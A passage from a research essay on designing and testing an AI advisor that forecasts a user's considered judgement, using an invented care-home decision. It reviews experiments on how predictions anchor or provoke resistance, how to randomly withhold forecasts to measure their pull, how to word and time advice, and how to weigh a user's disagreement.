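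Resistance moves a person's judgement away from the prediction. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm used the word reactance for the discomfort people feel when something threatens their freedom, which moves them to do the opposite. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) built a small model of this in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* In the model, a person enjoys believing that she has free will, and making a choice far from the prediction gives her evidence that she does. She therefore gives up a little of what she wanted so that her choice differs from the prediction. Even a prediction that exactly matches the choice she would otherwise have made becomes wrong once she reads it, whereas anchoring on that prediction would leave her choice unchanged.

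### Being told what you value

Some of the researchers behind the kidney project tested whether a made-up description of a person's values would change that person's choices. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) had participants choose repeatedly between a patient who would live longer with the kidney and a patient with more dependants. In a message supposedly from an AI model, they told each participant either that she cared about life expectancy or that she cared about dependants. They picked the message at random and told participants so at the end.

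In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read the message, and then chose again from the same ten pairs in a different order. Their choices hardly changed. They may have settled on a rule during the first round, since one of the two patients was the same in every pair, which made it easy to do so.

In the second study, some of the 322 participants read a message before making any choices, while a control group read none. The control group favoured life expectancy in 45% of their choices on average, compared with 56% among people told that they cared more about life expectancy. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, even on a lenient one-sided test. The message about dependants had no clear effect. People who disagreed with their message also seemed to go on to choose against it, but this is weak evidence of resistance, because someone who already cares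 most about dependants will reject a message that says otherwise and will favour dependants with or without it.

The third study, with 369 people, varied the supposed source of the message. The control group favoured life expectancy in 40% of choices. Participants who read that they cared about life expectancy favoured it in 45% of choices if the message was attributed to an AI and in 60% if it was attributed to a test by "expert psychologists". Only the increase to 60% was statistically significant. Chan and colleagues point out that the word "expert" may account for the difference. The message about dependants again had little effect, whichever source it was attributed to.

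So there is little evidence here that an AI's description changes moral choices, but the messages were random, so they fitted many participants badly. The daughter might find a forecast more convincing if it drew on her own messages, and even more convincing if a psychologist endorsed it.

Researchers have also given people false reports of the answers those people had just given. Chan and colleagues cite two such studies of political opinions. Hall and colleagues (2013) found that an inaccurate summary of people's answers could lead them to revise their views. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that the change lasted longer when people explained the position they supposedly held, even though it was the opposite of their original one. A forecast concerns a future answer rather than a past one, but a builder should still be careful about asking the daughter on Friday to explain why she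 might end up at 61, because she could persuade herself by explaining it.

### Being told what you will do

Bauer and Gill ran an experiment in which an investor could give 10 units of money to a borrower, the experimenters tripled them to 30, and the borrower decided how many to return. All 566 participants played the borrower. A model used 12 items from a questionnaire to predict whether each participant would return more than 10 units and so leave the investor with a profit. The table gives the average repayments.

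| What the borrower learned | Prediction: more than 10 | Prediction: 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction, which the investor had also seen | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| The prediction, which the investor had not seen | 13.22 | 10.45 |

Borrowers who received no prediction returned 12.15 units. Repayments therefore moved towards whichever prediction the borrower received. When the investor had seen an unflattering prediction and invested anyway, borrowers tended to conclude that the investor expected little back, and they returned even less. This extra drop fits the idea that borrowers felt licensed to return less. It did not appear when human experts made the prediction, possibly because borrowers then saw the investment as a real act of trust.

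The predictions mainly changed the behaviour of people they were wrong about. Borrowers whose questionnaire answers suggested a generous disposition returned 13.73 units without a prediction and 9.49 when they and the investor received one that underrated them. Less generous borrowers returned 9.41 without a prediction and 12.46 when the model overrated them. Correct predictions made no significant difference, which favours anchoring over the idea that people generally defy accurate forecasts. With the same model, measured accuracy was 19.4% higher when borrowers and investors both knew the prediction than when borrowers heard nothing, which is the same effect as the daughter's fall from 20 to 12, here found in a real experiment.

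Much of this effect came through borrowers' beliefs about what the investor expected, though. Once Bauer and Gill accounted for those beliefs, the direct effect of the prediction almost vanished. The daughter has no investor to satisfy, so the closest condition to hers is the one in which only the borrower knew the prediction. In that condition, the overall differences from 12.15 were only weakly significant.

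The method may also have encouraged borrowers to change their answers in response to the prediction. Borrowers stated what they would repay under each of the two possible predictions before learning which one the model had made. This lets researchers observe the response to a prediction the model didn't make, and earlier studies support the technique, but seeing the two cases side by side could prompt people to answer them differently. The question used to sort borrowers into generous and less generous types correctly classified only 63% of those who heard no prediction. Each unit was worth only ten cents, and the researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted.

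A larger experiment found a different pattern. Gorny and colleagues asked 754 people to divide 200 points, worth £2, between themselves and a stranger. They trained a model on about 15,700 earlier decisions of this kind and used it to predict whether each participant would give 0–50, 51–100 or 101–200 points. They computed a prediction for every participant but showed it only in some conditions.

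People who saw no prediction gave away 35.8% of the points, and people who saw one directly from the AI gave 31.5%. The prediction did not significantly change how far their gifts fell outside the predicted range. Much of the reduction occurred among gifts within the range, where people without a prediction gave 46.8% and those with one gave about 41%. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because it groups people by what they did after reading the prediction. A person who reads that she will give between 51 and 100 points may feel that 51 is good enough. The daughter might similarly take her range of 30 to 60 to mean that anything within it is respectable. Judging an advisor only by how often people's choices fall within their predicted ranges would miss this shift.

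Gorny and colleagues suspect that people were resisting the prediction. Among people who scored high on a questionnaire about reactance, those who saw the AI's prediction finished about 3.6 percentage points further below their predicted range, on average, than those who didn't. But they found this in an exploratory analysis of part of the sample, and resistance alone doesn't explain why people would assert their freedom by keeping more money.

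In another condition, three human overseers who regularly used AI tools tried the predictor beforehand. Two approved it and one rejected it. Each participant in this condition got one overseer's decision at random. Approval made no detectable difference compared with a prediction that came straight from the AI. But participants gave only about 29% when they were told that an expert had found the tool unhelpful and that they would therefore not see their prediction. They had no prediction to follow or defy, so the explanation for withholding it must have affected them.

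An older study found clearer defiance. As Gorny and colleagues report, Hannah and colleagues (1975) told people that a personality test had predicted which of two card designs they would prefer. Participants chose against the prediction more often when the researchers claimed medium or high accuracy than when they claimed low accuracy. This suggests that a better reputation for accuracy could make some people resist more. It doesn't show that the daughter would defy a forecast about her father, because participants lost nothing by picking the other card.

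### Knowing that a prediction exists

People may respond to a prediction even if they never see it. The preprint *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people, based on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A participant chooses between taking two boxes, A and B, and taking only box B. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that she will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The prediction is final before she chooses, so taking both boxes always earns $1 more than taking box B alone.

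In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the certain dollar when they falsely believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined what was in the box. In the second study, which had 601 participants and also involved no real AI predictions, the corresponding shares were 42–45% and 15%.

A participant has a reason to take box B alone if she treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she thinks the AI is right with probability p, box B alone is worth 3p dollars on average and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − p), so box B alone is better if p is above two-thirds. But participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who gave up the dollar were no more confident in it than those who kept it, so belief in the AI's accuracy can't explain the choice by itself. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how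 closely they tie what they do to what they expect themselves to do.

A third study gave 303 participants hypothetical decisions, such as whether to accept a second job interview when the first company had already predicted whether they would look elsewhere. Participants gave up the extra option, such as the second interview, in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction.

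In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game five times and learned the prediction after each round. The AI always predicted box B alone for one group and both boxes for the other. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% even though the AI's predictions never changed, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came mainly from the group predicted to take both boxes. Box B was always empty for that group, so anyone who chose it alone earned nothing and had a reason to take both next time. Ordinary learning from rewards could explain much of the rise, and the advisor doesn't reward the daughter for matching its forecast.

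The earlier studies in the preprint are more relevant to testing an advisor. Under the protocol in the previous section, participants know that a third party holds a forecast of their judgement, and some will try to guess it. The effect is probably smaller when no money depends on the forecast, but a builder can't assume that hiding the forecast removes all its influence.

### What carries over to a considered judgement

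None of these experiments asked people to reflect for days and then state a judgement.

| Study | What people heard about themselves | What it concerned | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A random description | Moral values | Weak effect from an AI, stronger from "expert psychologists", for one of two messages |
| Bauer and Gill | A model's prediction | Behaviour towards an investor | Repayments moved towards wrong predictions |
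| Gorny and colleagues | A model's prediction, as a range | Generosity to a stranger | Less generosity, no significant move out of the range |
| Naito and Shirado | That a hidden prediction existed | Choice between boxes | More people gave up a certain dollar |

Research on film recommendations is closer to the daughter's case in one way, because a film rating, like her score, is an opinion on a scale. Cosley and colleagues studied displayed ratings in 2003. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013, cited in Bauer and Gill) found that showing consumers their predicted ratings can bias the ratings they then give. A recommender that learns from those ratings is partly learning from its own predictions. But people can rate a film in a few seconds, and little depends on the answer.

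These findings justify measuring the pull, but the builder can't use them to predict how large it will be. Three days with a briefing and a critic might weaken an anchor set on Friday evening. But the pull might also last all weekend, because the daughter cares far more about this decision than about a film, has no obviously correct answer to rely on, and might keep thinking about the 61, a forecast that used her own history.

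### Withholding the forecast at random

The builder can measure how much a forecast changes people's judgement by hiding it from some of them at random. The experiment by Gorny and colleagues is an example to follow, since they computed predictions for everyone, whether or not they displayed them. For the daughter's case, the builder can keep the protocol from the previous section and add two steps. Before the weekend, the builder explains that chance will decide who sees a forecast, and asks for consent. After the third party has stored the forecasts, a coin toss decides whether each participant sees hers at the point where the finished advisor would display it.

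The forecast's errors in the group that doesn't see it estimate its real accuracy. The difference between the two groups estimates the effect of seeing it. Telling people about the coin toss beforehand is important. In the experiment on dividing money, people who believed an expert had rejected the tool behaved differently from those who simply received no prediction.

The builder should compare the forecast's typical error in each group as well as the average scores, because a forecast can influence people without changing their average. The error is the distance between the forecast and the person's final score. Suppose two people both see a forecast of 61, and unaided reflection would bring one to 41 and the other to 81. A pull of 0.4 moves each of them 40% of the way to the forecast, so they finish at 49 and 73. Their average is still 61, but both errors have fallen from 20 to 12. If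 the typical error is 12 among people who saw the forecast and 20 among those who didn't, the estimated pull is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. With 150 people in each group, the builder would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a pull of 0.2, assuming that errors follow a normal curve and everyone has the same pull.

Pull will differ between people. If half the participants move toward the forecast with a pull of 0.4 and half move away from it with a pull of −0.4, an error of 20 becomes 12 in the first group and 28 in the second, so the average error is still 20. The builder could measure reactance on Friday, before the coin toss, and decide in advance to report results separately for people with high and low reactance.

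Another way to estimate the pull is to randomise which of two honest forecasts people see. For the daughter, a forecast based on the group and her earlier shifts gives 61, and one that also uses the dialogue gives 45. If people like her finish 6.4 points higher on average after seeing the first than after seeing the second, the pull is 6.4 divided by the 16-point gap between the forecasts, or 0.4. This is acceptable only while the builder doesn't know which forecast is more accurate, and only if the builder explains to each person what hers includes. Adding a random 10 points to the forecast would be simpler, but it would deceive someone about a decision that affects her father.

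Naito and Shirado's results are a reason to add a smaller third group. Its members would agree at the start that the researchers will explain part of the study only afterwards, and they would hear nothing about a forecast until Monday night. If their scores resemble those of the hidden group, knowing about a stored forecast probably makes little difference.

The builder also needs a final score from everyone, including people who stop early. Someone who reads 61 soon after entering 70 may decide that no more thought is needed and cancel the critic. If the builder analysed only the people who completed the procedure, the results would leave out this effect of the forecast. The daughter may also tell her brother the number, and he may keep repeating it to her over the weekend. Forbidding this would make the test more controlled but less like ordinary use, so the builder should let her discuss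 the number and ask her to record that she did.

A builder who knows the average pull might be able to correct a group's average score by arithmetic, without a hidden group, but the correction is unreliable for one person. With an average pull of 0.4, the daughter's final score of 49 after a forecast of 61 implies an unaided score of (49 − 0.4 × 61)/0.6 = 41. But if her own pull was 0.2, the same 49 implies 46, and if it was 0.6, it implies 31.

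The hidden group is also the best source of data for improving the system. Suppose people like the daughter would all reach 41 unaided, but see a forecast of 61 and finish at 49. A system retrained on their scores will show 49 to the next such group, who will finish at about 44. The forecast's error, measured against the unaided score of 41, will have fallen from 20 to 8. Training on scores from people who hadn't seen a forecast would have removed the error entirely. If the pull is constant and below 1, repeated retraining still gets to 41 in the end. It may not if the pull varies with the forecast. For example, a forecast of 70 might persuade the daughter to stop worrying and finish near 70, while a forecast of 30 might shame her into finishing near 30. The system would look accurate to its builder in both cases.

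If the forecast helps, the people who don't see it make a real decision without that help, and if it misleads, the people who do see it are harmed. A builder can reveal the hidden forecasts after the final score, but by then the daughter may have little use for hers. The test also takes many more weekends, because in two groups of 150 people, only the 150 who don't see their forecasts give clean measurements of accuracy.

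One trial isn't enough, because the prediction's influence on people's judgement may grow as they come to trust the advisor, or shrink after it has been wrong a few times. After release, the builder could keep hiding the prediction for a random sample, perhaps one in ten, of the decisions where the user has agreed to this. The user would then have to complete the whole reflection procedure for those decisions, even if she had hoped the advisor would let her skip it.

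## Choosing what to show, when and in what words

How much a forecast influences the daughter probably depends on how it appears on her screen. She could see "45" in large type before she enters anything, a question about her father's nights after she enters 70, or nothing at all. Researchers have tested several of these options, but mostly with advice about defendants, treatments and careers rather than forecasts of a considered judgement.

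### Whether to show anything

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a system to give advice only when it was likely to help. In their experiment, 1,096 people each read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another crime or fail to appear in court if released before trial. A risk algorithm made its own estimates.

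Noti and Chen took 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment and marked whether the algorithm had come closer to the truth than the person in each case. They then trained a second model to recognise the cases where the algorithm was closer, using the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own estimate. In the table, a perfect score is 1, and the score falls with the square of the error.

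| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after making their own estimate | 0.770 |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

People with the trained model saw advice in 37% of cases and still did slightly better than people who always saw it. Showing advice less often didn't help by itself, since random timing did worse than constant advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so on this measure people would have done even better by copying it.

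To adapt the method, a builder can replace the known outcome with the score that people reach after the reflection procedure. For each earlier participant who saw no forecast, the builder marks whether the forecast or the first answer came closer to the final score. The midpoint between the daughter's first answer of 70 and the forecast of 45 is 57.5, so the forecast is closer if her final score would be below 57.5. If errors follow a normal curve, the chance of this is about 86%. The cruder estimate of 61 has a wider range and only about a 60% chance of being closer than her first answer, so the builder might reasonably show nothing until she has answered a few questions.

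A closer forecast can still be useless if she ignores it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, therefore compare the errors in people's decisions with and without the information:

value of showing = expected error without it − expected error with it

They prove that a system allowed to show information in only a fixed share of cases does best by choosing the cases where the information has the highest value, and by showing nothing where the value is negative. For the daughter, the limit might be her patience, because she has dozens of decisions to make this month and may read only three forecasts properly. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes a similar method that also accounts for how confident the person is and how likely she is to accept the advice.

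One risk of selective advice is that people may give it too much weight. Noti and Chen found that people who always saw the algorithm's estimate moved about a third of the way towards it, while people who saw it only in randomly chosen cases moved about three-quarters of the way. They call this a scarcity effect, although their design can't rule out other causes. If the daughter sees a forecast only twice a year, she may rely on it heavily even when it is wrong.

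The trained model also changed which mistakes people made. People with the trained model wrongly rated fewer law-abiding defendants as high-risk than people with constant advice (23% against 38%), but they missed more defendants who broke their release terms (51% against 42%). An advisor could similarly give fewer false warnings that a view will change but miss more real changes.

People may also react to the AI's silence. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions, with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. They chose the silent cases at random and kept the quality of the advice equal. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about money accepted more advice from the selective system, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with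 their own views. Other people tended to accept less. The daughter knows her father well but is new to care homes, so she could react either way.

A blank screen could mean that she will probably stay at 70, or that the system knows too little about her to make a forecast. The builder should tell her which, since the first is itself a forecast.

### Before she answers, afterwards or on request

Asking the person for her own answer before advising her has the best support. In an earlier experiment that Noti and Chen describe, the most accurate estimates about defendants came from people who made their own before seeing the algorithm's. Their first estimate was better than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, but in about a third of those it still got worse after they saw the algorithm's.

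Late advice may also have too little effect. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of user reviews swayed readers more when they came before the reviews, and that readers who saw the summary afterwards often didn't revise their opinion. According to research reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, although clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. Someone who has just entered 70 may therefore discount a forecast of 45, even though a forecast that far from their own answer would be among the most useful to hear if it is right.

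The builder could instead let her ask for the forecast, but people may ask less often when the stakes are high. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice much less often when money was at stake. Giacchetta and colleagues found signs that people follow information more when they have asked for it than when it appears automatically. A daughter who asks may therefore give the forecast more weight, and she may be asking because she hopes to hear that she can sign the papers.

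### A verdict, a range or the considerations

A verdict is quick to read and easy to follow without checking. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants moved towards the treatments an AI mentioned about as much when its advice was poor as when it was good. When the advice was poor, choosing a treatment close to the suggested one, instead of the suggestion itself, helped preserve the quality of the decision. A single number may also make it harder for the daughter to remain undecided, since AI advice made people less willing to answer "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong.

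A range shows her that the forecast is uncertain. But she may treat any score inside it as good enough, and she may reasonably see little point in a range as wide as 41 to 81.

The builder could instead show the considerations that the system predicts will influence her judgement. In the invented forecast, these are the affordable night care she doesn't know about and the conversation she hasn't had with her father. She can ring the council about the care and talk to her father, but she can't check "45" on a Friday evening.

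This works only if she examines the reasons. Research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* found that an explanation can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. I would show the considerations without the number at first, and include those that usually move people the other way, so that the list isn't just a case for keeping him at home. The builder also has to update the forecast after she reads the list, because part of the predicted 25-point fall depended on her not knowing about night care.

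### Questions alone, or questions with information

Advice phrased as questions leaves the person to do the thinking. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment in which people identified flawed statements more accurately when an AI gave feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw directly.

In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years, and later excluded two of them. One group wrote their thoughts in a blank text box. People in the other three groups exchanged at least ten messages with a chatbot, which only asked questions in one group, only gave advice in another, and combined questions with guidance in the third.

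Raters who didn't know which condition each person was in counted the reasons and strategies that came up. People who received questions with guidance produced significantly more of them than any other group. They also revealed more about themselves than people who received only advice. Eight of the 20 people in the advice group complained of long, overloaded messages. People in the questions-only group found some questions irrelevant or hard to answer.

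But participants' own ratings of how deeply they had thought did not differ between the groups. The raters counted the strategies participants mentioned, and the chatbot made strategies easier to mention by suggesting them, so the count may partly reflect its suggestions. Park and colleagues didn't test whether anyone made a better decision. They later built a chatbot of this kind for junior researchers, who responded positively to about 65% of its replies in 223 conversations.

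The quality of the questions also matters. In early feedback on the writing aid *Critical Inker* (2026), some users were annoyed by questions they felt they had already answered. A tired daughter will probably close the chat if a chatbot asks for the third time how she feels about her father's safety.

In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) designed an agent to ask about whatever the user has neglected. It sorts her thoughts into internal (such as feelings and values), external (such as money and other people) and drawn from experience. It scores each category by adding the number of thoughts to the number of supporting details. Suppose the daughter writes three thoughts about falls and fees with four details, one remark about guilt with no details, and nothing from experience. She scores 7 for external thoughts, 1 for internal and 0 for experience, so the agent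 might ask what she remembers from when her mother was ill. At other turns, it asks her to say more about a thought she has barely developed.

The experiment involved 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to change jobs or care for a relative. They first wrote down their thoughts alone. Half then talked to this agent and half to a baseline agent, which used the same language model and had the same goals but kept no profile of the user. Among those who talked to this agent, 72% agreed that the questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% in the baseline group. Similar shares, 72% and 79% respectively, thought the questions had helped them elaborate.

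The baseline agent pushed people towards analytical language whatever their initial style, while the adaptive agent largely preserved it. Tarvirdians and colleagues sorted people by their initial writing into reserved, intuition-dominant and emotion-dominant groups. No analytical group emerged, so the study shows little about how such an agent would suit an analytical person.

Some of the agent's advantage probably came from the measures themselves. Its script included questions about what the user's heart wanted and what her gut feelings were, so users could easily agree that the questions brought in heart and gut. The researchers also counted past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, and people tend to use the past tense when asked about past experience. They did not measure the quality of decisions. Ten participants across the two groups were frustrated that they got only questions, or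 had expected advice as well.

### Meeting a future self

A more vivid display would let the daughter talk to a simulation of herself. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were torn between two options, such as graduate school and a job. Most talked for 7 to 10 minutes with one or more avatars of themselves 30 years older, each with an aged version of their face and a copy of their voice. Each avatar spoke as someone who had taken one of the options and whose life had gone well. The 37 people in the control group thought about the decision as they usually would.

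| Avatars | People | What changed | In the control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | 38 | 18.4% moved to A | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Option B only | 39 | 15.4% moved to B | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | 38 | 34.2% moved to A or B | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and a new option C | 40 | 20.0% chose the new option | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The abstract describes the effects of the single avatars as significant, but neither meets the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper also gives two different figures, 5.3% and 2.7%, for the share of the control group that moved to option B. The two-avatar result is stronger, but changing one's mind after a pleasant conversation isn't necessarily an improvement. Changes in inner conflict about the decision and in sense of control did not differ significantly between conditions, and the study did not follow up on what participants did.

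The third option is the most useful idea here for the advisor. The daughter's scale covers only one move into one home, so it leaves out live-in care and a fortnight's trial stay. A builder could offer these in plain text. I would not give the forecast her face and voice. If a woman who looked like her said, as if it were already Monday evening, that she had kept her father at home, the daughter would find it hard to treat this as an estimate with a wide range.

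### Three versions of the message

The following messages are invented, and all of them use the forecast of 45. The shortest is:

> If you thought this through, you would decide against the move.

This is a claim about what she will decide, although the system predicted only what she would judge. It expresses no uncertainty, even though the forecast gives about a one in three chance that she would still favour the move. It mentions no evidence and no gaps in the system's information, and it implies that she hasn't been thinking.

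A more careful version matches the forecast:

> If you took three days, read the briefing and talked with the critic, you would probably score the move at about 45, with an 80% chance of a score between 30 and 60.

She can test this claim by going through the procedure. But she has to work out for herself that the range includes both sides of the question, and a tired reader may remember only the 45. She also can't tell whether the number comes from her own messages, from other people or from a guess.

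The third version is longer:

> You scored the move at 70 tonight. If you took three days, read the briefing and talked to the critic, you would probably finish lower, between 30 and 60. There is about a one in three chance that you would still favour the move. This estimate is based on the results of several hundred people who faced a similar decision, your four earlier weekends, and two things you mentioned: you can't afford help at night, and you haven't asked your father about the move since the spring. It can't take account of what he will tell you. It estimates your view and doesn't settle what is best for him.

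Here the uncertainty is about which side she would end up on, which is what she most wants to know. She can also correct the evidence. If she did ask her father last Tuesday, the system adds back the 4 points it had subtracted, giving 49, close to an even chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for future selves, along with the label "This is one possible future, not a prediction". The advisor can't honestly use that label, because its message is a prediction.

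The main fault of the third version is its length. A builder could show the first three sentences and the one about her father, and put the rest behind a button. The builder could also add "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues (2024), cited by Wolczynski and colleagues, found that first-person statements of uncertainty can reduce over-reliance when people look up information. But in a message about her own mind, the "I" may sound like somebody who knows her.

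### Forethought's proposals

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) contains draft text for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Its author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative. The author invented four scenarios, wrote the replies they hoped for, and compared these with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems often gave a detailed analysis straight away, when the author wanted them to ask whether the user was going about the decision in the right way.

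Under the draft, an AI would be "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It would:

- ask clarifying questions, but give a recommendation if the user wants one and has provided enough context
- suggest alternatives when the user sees only two options
- mention likely biases as ones that anybody in the same position might have
- ask, when the stakes are unusually high, whether the user should decide so quickly or alone
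- raise ethical considerations openly and separately from the answer to the question
- disagree directly and briefly, and then help anyway unless the request is harmful

The draft suggests asking whether the user would thank the AI for reframing the question, "either now or in hindsight". Answering that requires predicting a considered judgement, and an AI could get it wrong. The proposed AI also has its own view of what is good, which the advisor does not need. If a builder combines the two designs, the daughter should be able to see which sentences are predictions of her view and which are arguments for another one.

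Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough research note, describes tools that could accompany such a message. One is a reflection coach that lets the user do most of the talking, helps her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want, and refers her to experts if she is in a mental health crisis. Another looks for signs of tiredness or hurry and responds in steps, ranging from doing nothing to a small visual cue, gentle questions or an explicit warning. Such a tool might hold back the daughter's forecast at eleven at night and offer it at breakfast. *Design Sketches* expects a system like this to be annoying unless it is very reliable. These are proposals, and neither document reports a test with users.

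### A default sequence

The builder needs to set a default for each kind of decision and let the daughter change it. A low-stakes decision might be which day her father goes to his lunch club. Moving him into the home is high-stakes because it affects someone else and would be hard to undo. It becomes urgent if the home calls at six to say it will give the room to another family at eight.

| Decision | Step | What it rests on |
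|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes | She gives her own answer | Evidence from estimates about defendants |
| | The advisor shows a forecast only if it is likely to be closer than her answer to her considered judgement | Evidence from Noti and Chen, who knew the true outcomes |
| | The forecast appears as one sentence with a range | Judgement |
| High-stakes | She gives a score and her reasons before seeing anything | Evidence for answering first, judgement for recording reasons |
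| | The advisor suggests taking three days and asks whether there are other options | Judgement, in line with Forethought's draft |
| | It asks questions and supplies facts for both sides | Evidence that questions with guidance draw out more reasons, but not that they improve decisions |
| | It shows the forecast after her final score, or earlier if she asks or decides to skip the procedure | Judgement, informed by evidence that predictions can influence people |
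| Urgent | It asks whether the deadline is real and whether a trial stay is possible | Judgement |
| | She gives a quick score | Evidence from estimates about defendants |
| | It shows the range, the chance that she would end up on either side and the most important unknown | Judgement |
| | It offers a date for reconsidering the decision | Judgement, in line with Forethought's draft |

Under the high-stakes default, the advisor normally shows her no number on Friday. If she completes the three days, she can compare the forecast with her own score on Monday. If she would otherwise sign on Saturday morning, the advisor should show her the forecast before she signs, because it may be her only sign that her view is likely to change. When there is no time to reflect, as for the surgeon at 3 a.m., the advisor has to give the forecast immediately. In a similar case among Forethought's sample replies,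 an executive has no time for a longer process. The AI gives a recommendation, admits that its own view of what is good for society influenced it, and suggests that he decide today but plan to revisit how he makes such decisions.

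## What to do when the person and the prediction agree or disagree

Suppose the daughter enters 70 on Friday night, then asks for the forecast and reads that three days of reflection would probably bring her to about 45. She replies that this is nonsense, because the district nurse told her yesterday that her father can no longer get up off the floor by himself. The system didn't have this information, so she may well be right, though she may also be tired and giving the first reason that comes to mind.

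If she had already finished the three days, any gap between the forecast and her Monday score would be the forecast's error. A system that learns from considered judgements can at best reproduce them. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) makes this point about software that learns from the verdicts of hospital ethics committees. The software might stand in for a committee that has no time to meet, but there is no reason to expect it to be right more often than the committee. Disagreements are harder to settle earlier, when the forecast contradicts a first answer and nobody yet knows the considered judgement.

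### Five causes and five questions

| Cause of the disagreement | Question for the daughter | An answer that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong about her | "Here are the messages and answers behind the estimate. Do they describe you?" | "That one was a joke to my cousin" |
| She knows a fact that the system lacks | "What do you know about this that you haven't entered?" | "The nurse says he can't get up off the floor" |
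| She has reflected too little | "What is the best argument against your answer, and what do you say to it?" | "I haven't really thought about it" |
| Her values have changed | "Would you have answered differently a year ago, and do you stand by the change?" | "I'd have been horrified, but I was wrong" |
| The builder specified the procedure badly | "If you went through the three days and came out at 45, would you trust that answer?" | "No. My brother picked the critic" |

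The nurse's news has already affected the daughter's score of 70, so it isn't a reason for her to go higher. But the system can learn from it that the 70 depends partly on a fact the briefing won't change, which makes the score much less likely to fall than if it had depended on her not knowing about night care.

The question about the best opposing argument is adapted from Cailloux and Meinard's test, in which a view counts only if it survives objections. It is a rough test, because articulate people can defend a view they will drop within days, and an exhausted daughter may struggle to defend one she has held for years.

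Better prediction can fix most of these problems, but not a bad procedure. If her brother chose a critic who thinks that only selfish people use care homes, she would have little reason to care about the forecast of 45, even if it were perfectly accurate. The builder should then change the procedure and make a new forecast.

### How much weight her reply deserves

The arithmetic is easiest if the advisor only raises a flag when it expects someone's view to cross the midpoint, at the rates from the 100-question example: 20% of answers change, and it flags 50% of those and 10% of the rest. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a change by how much likelier the flag is when a change is coming:

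odds of a change after the flag = (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.50 / 0.10) = 0.25 × 5 = 1.25

Odds of 1.25 to 1 are a probability of 1.25/2.25, which is the 56% from that example. The daughter then mentions the nurse. Suppose that people whose views are about to change are only a third as likely to name a relevant fact that the system lacked:

odds after she names the fact = 1.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.42

The probability falls to 0.42/1.42, or about 29%. Other replies would change it by different amounts. The ratios in this table are also invented, except for the one-third.

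| What she does after the flag | How likely this is if her view will change, relative to if it won't | Chance that her view will change |
|---|---|---|
| Says only that she is sure | Equally likely | 56% |
| Names a fact, in a group where people about to change often do so too | Two-thirds as likely | 45% |
| Names a relevant fact the system lacked | A third as likely | 29% |
| Admits that she hasn't thought about the other side | Twice as likely | 71% |

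The builder has to measure these ratios from earlier participants. If 15% of those who changed their view after a flag had named a missing fact, compared with 45% of those who kept it, the ratio is a third. Whoever decides which facts count as relevant should not know whether each participant kept or changed their view. People who want to keep an answer are good at finding facts that support it. If people who go on to change their view name such facts just as often, the ratio will be close to 1 and naming a fact should hardly change the forecast.

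Where the system can take in the new fact directly, it should do that instead. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a weather forecaster who gives rain a 5% chance, not knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt her 5%, and you shouldn't ignore her either. If you trust how she reasons, your probability should be the one she would give if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, if P is your probability, P′ is the advisor's, H is the claim and X is whatever you know that she doesn't, then

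P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

Elga calls an advisor whom you treat this way a guru. For the daughter, the rule means entering the nurse's visit and running the forecast again. The system must then drop the one-third discount, or it will count the visit twice.

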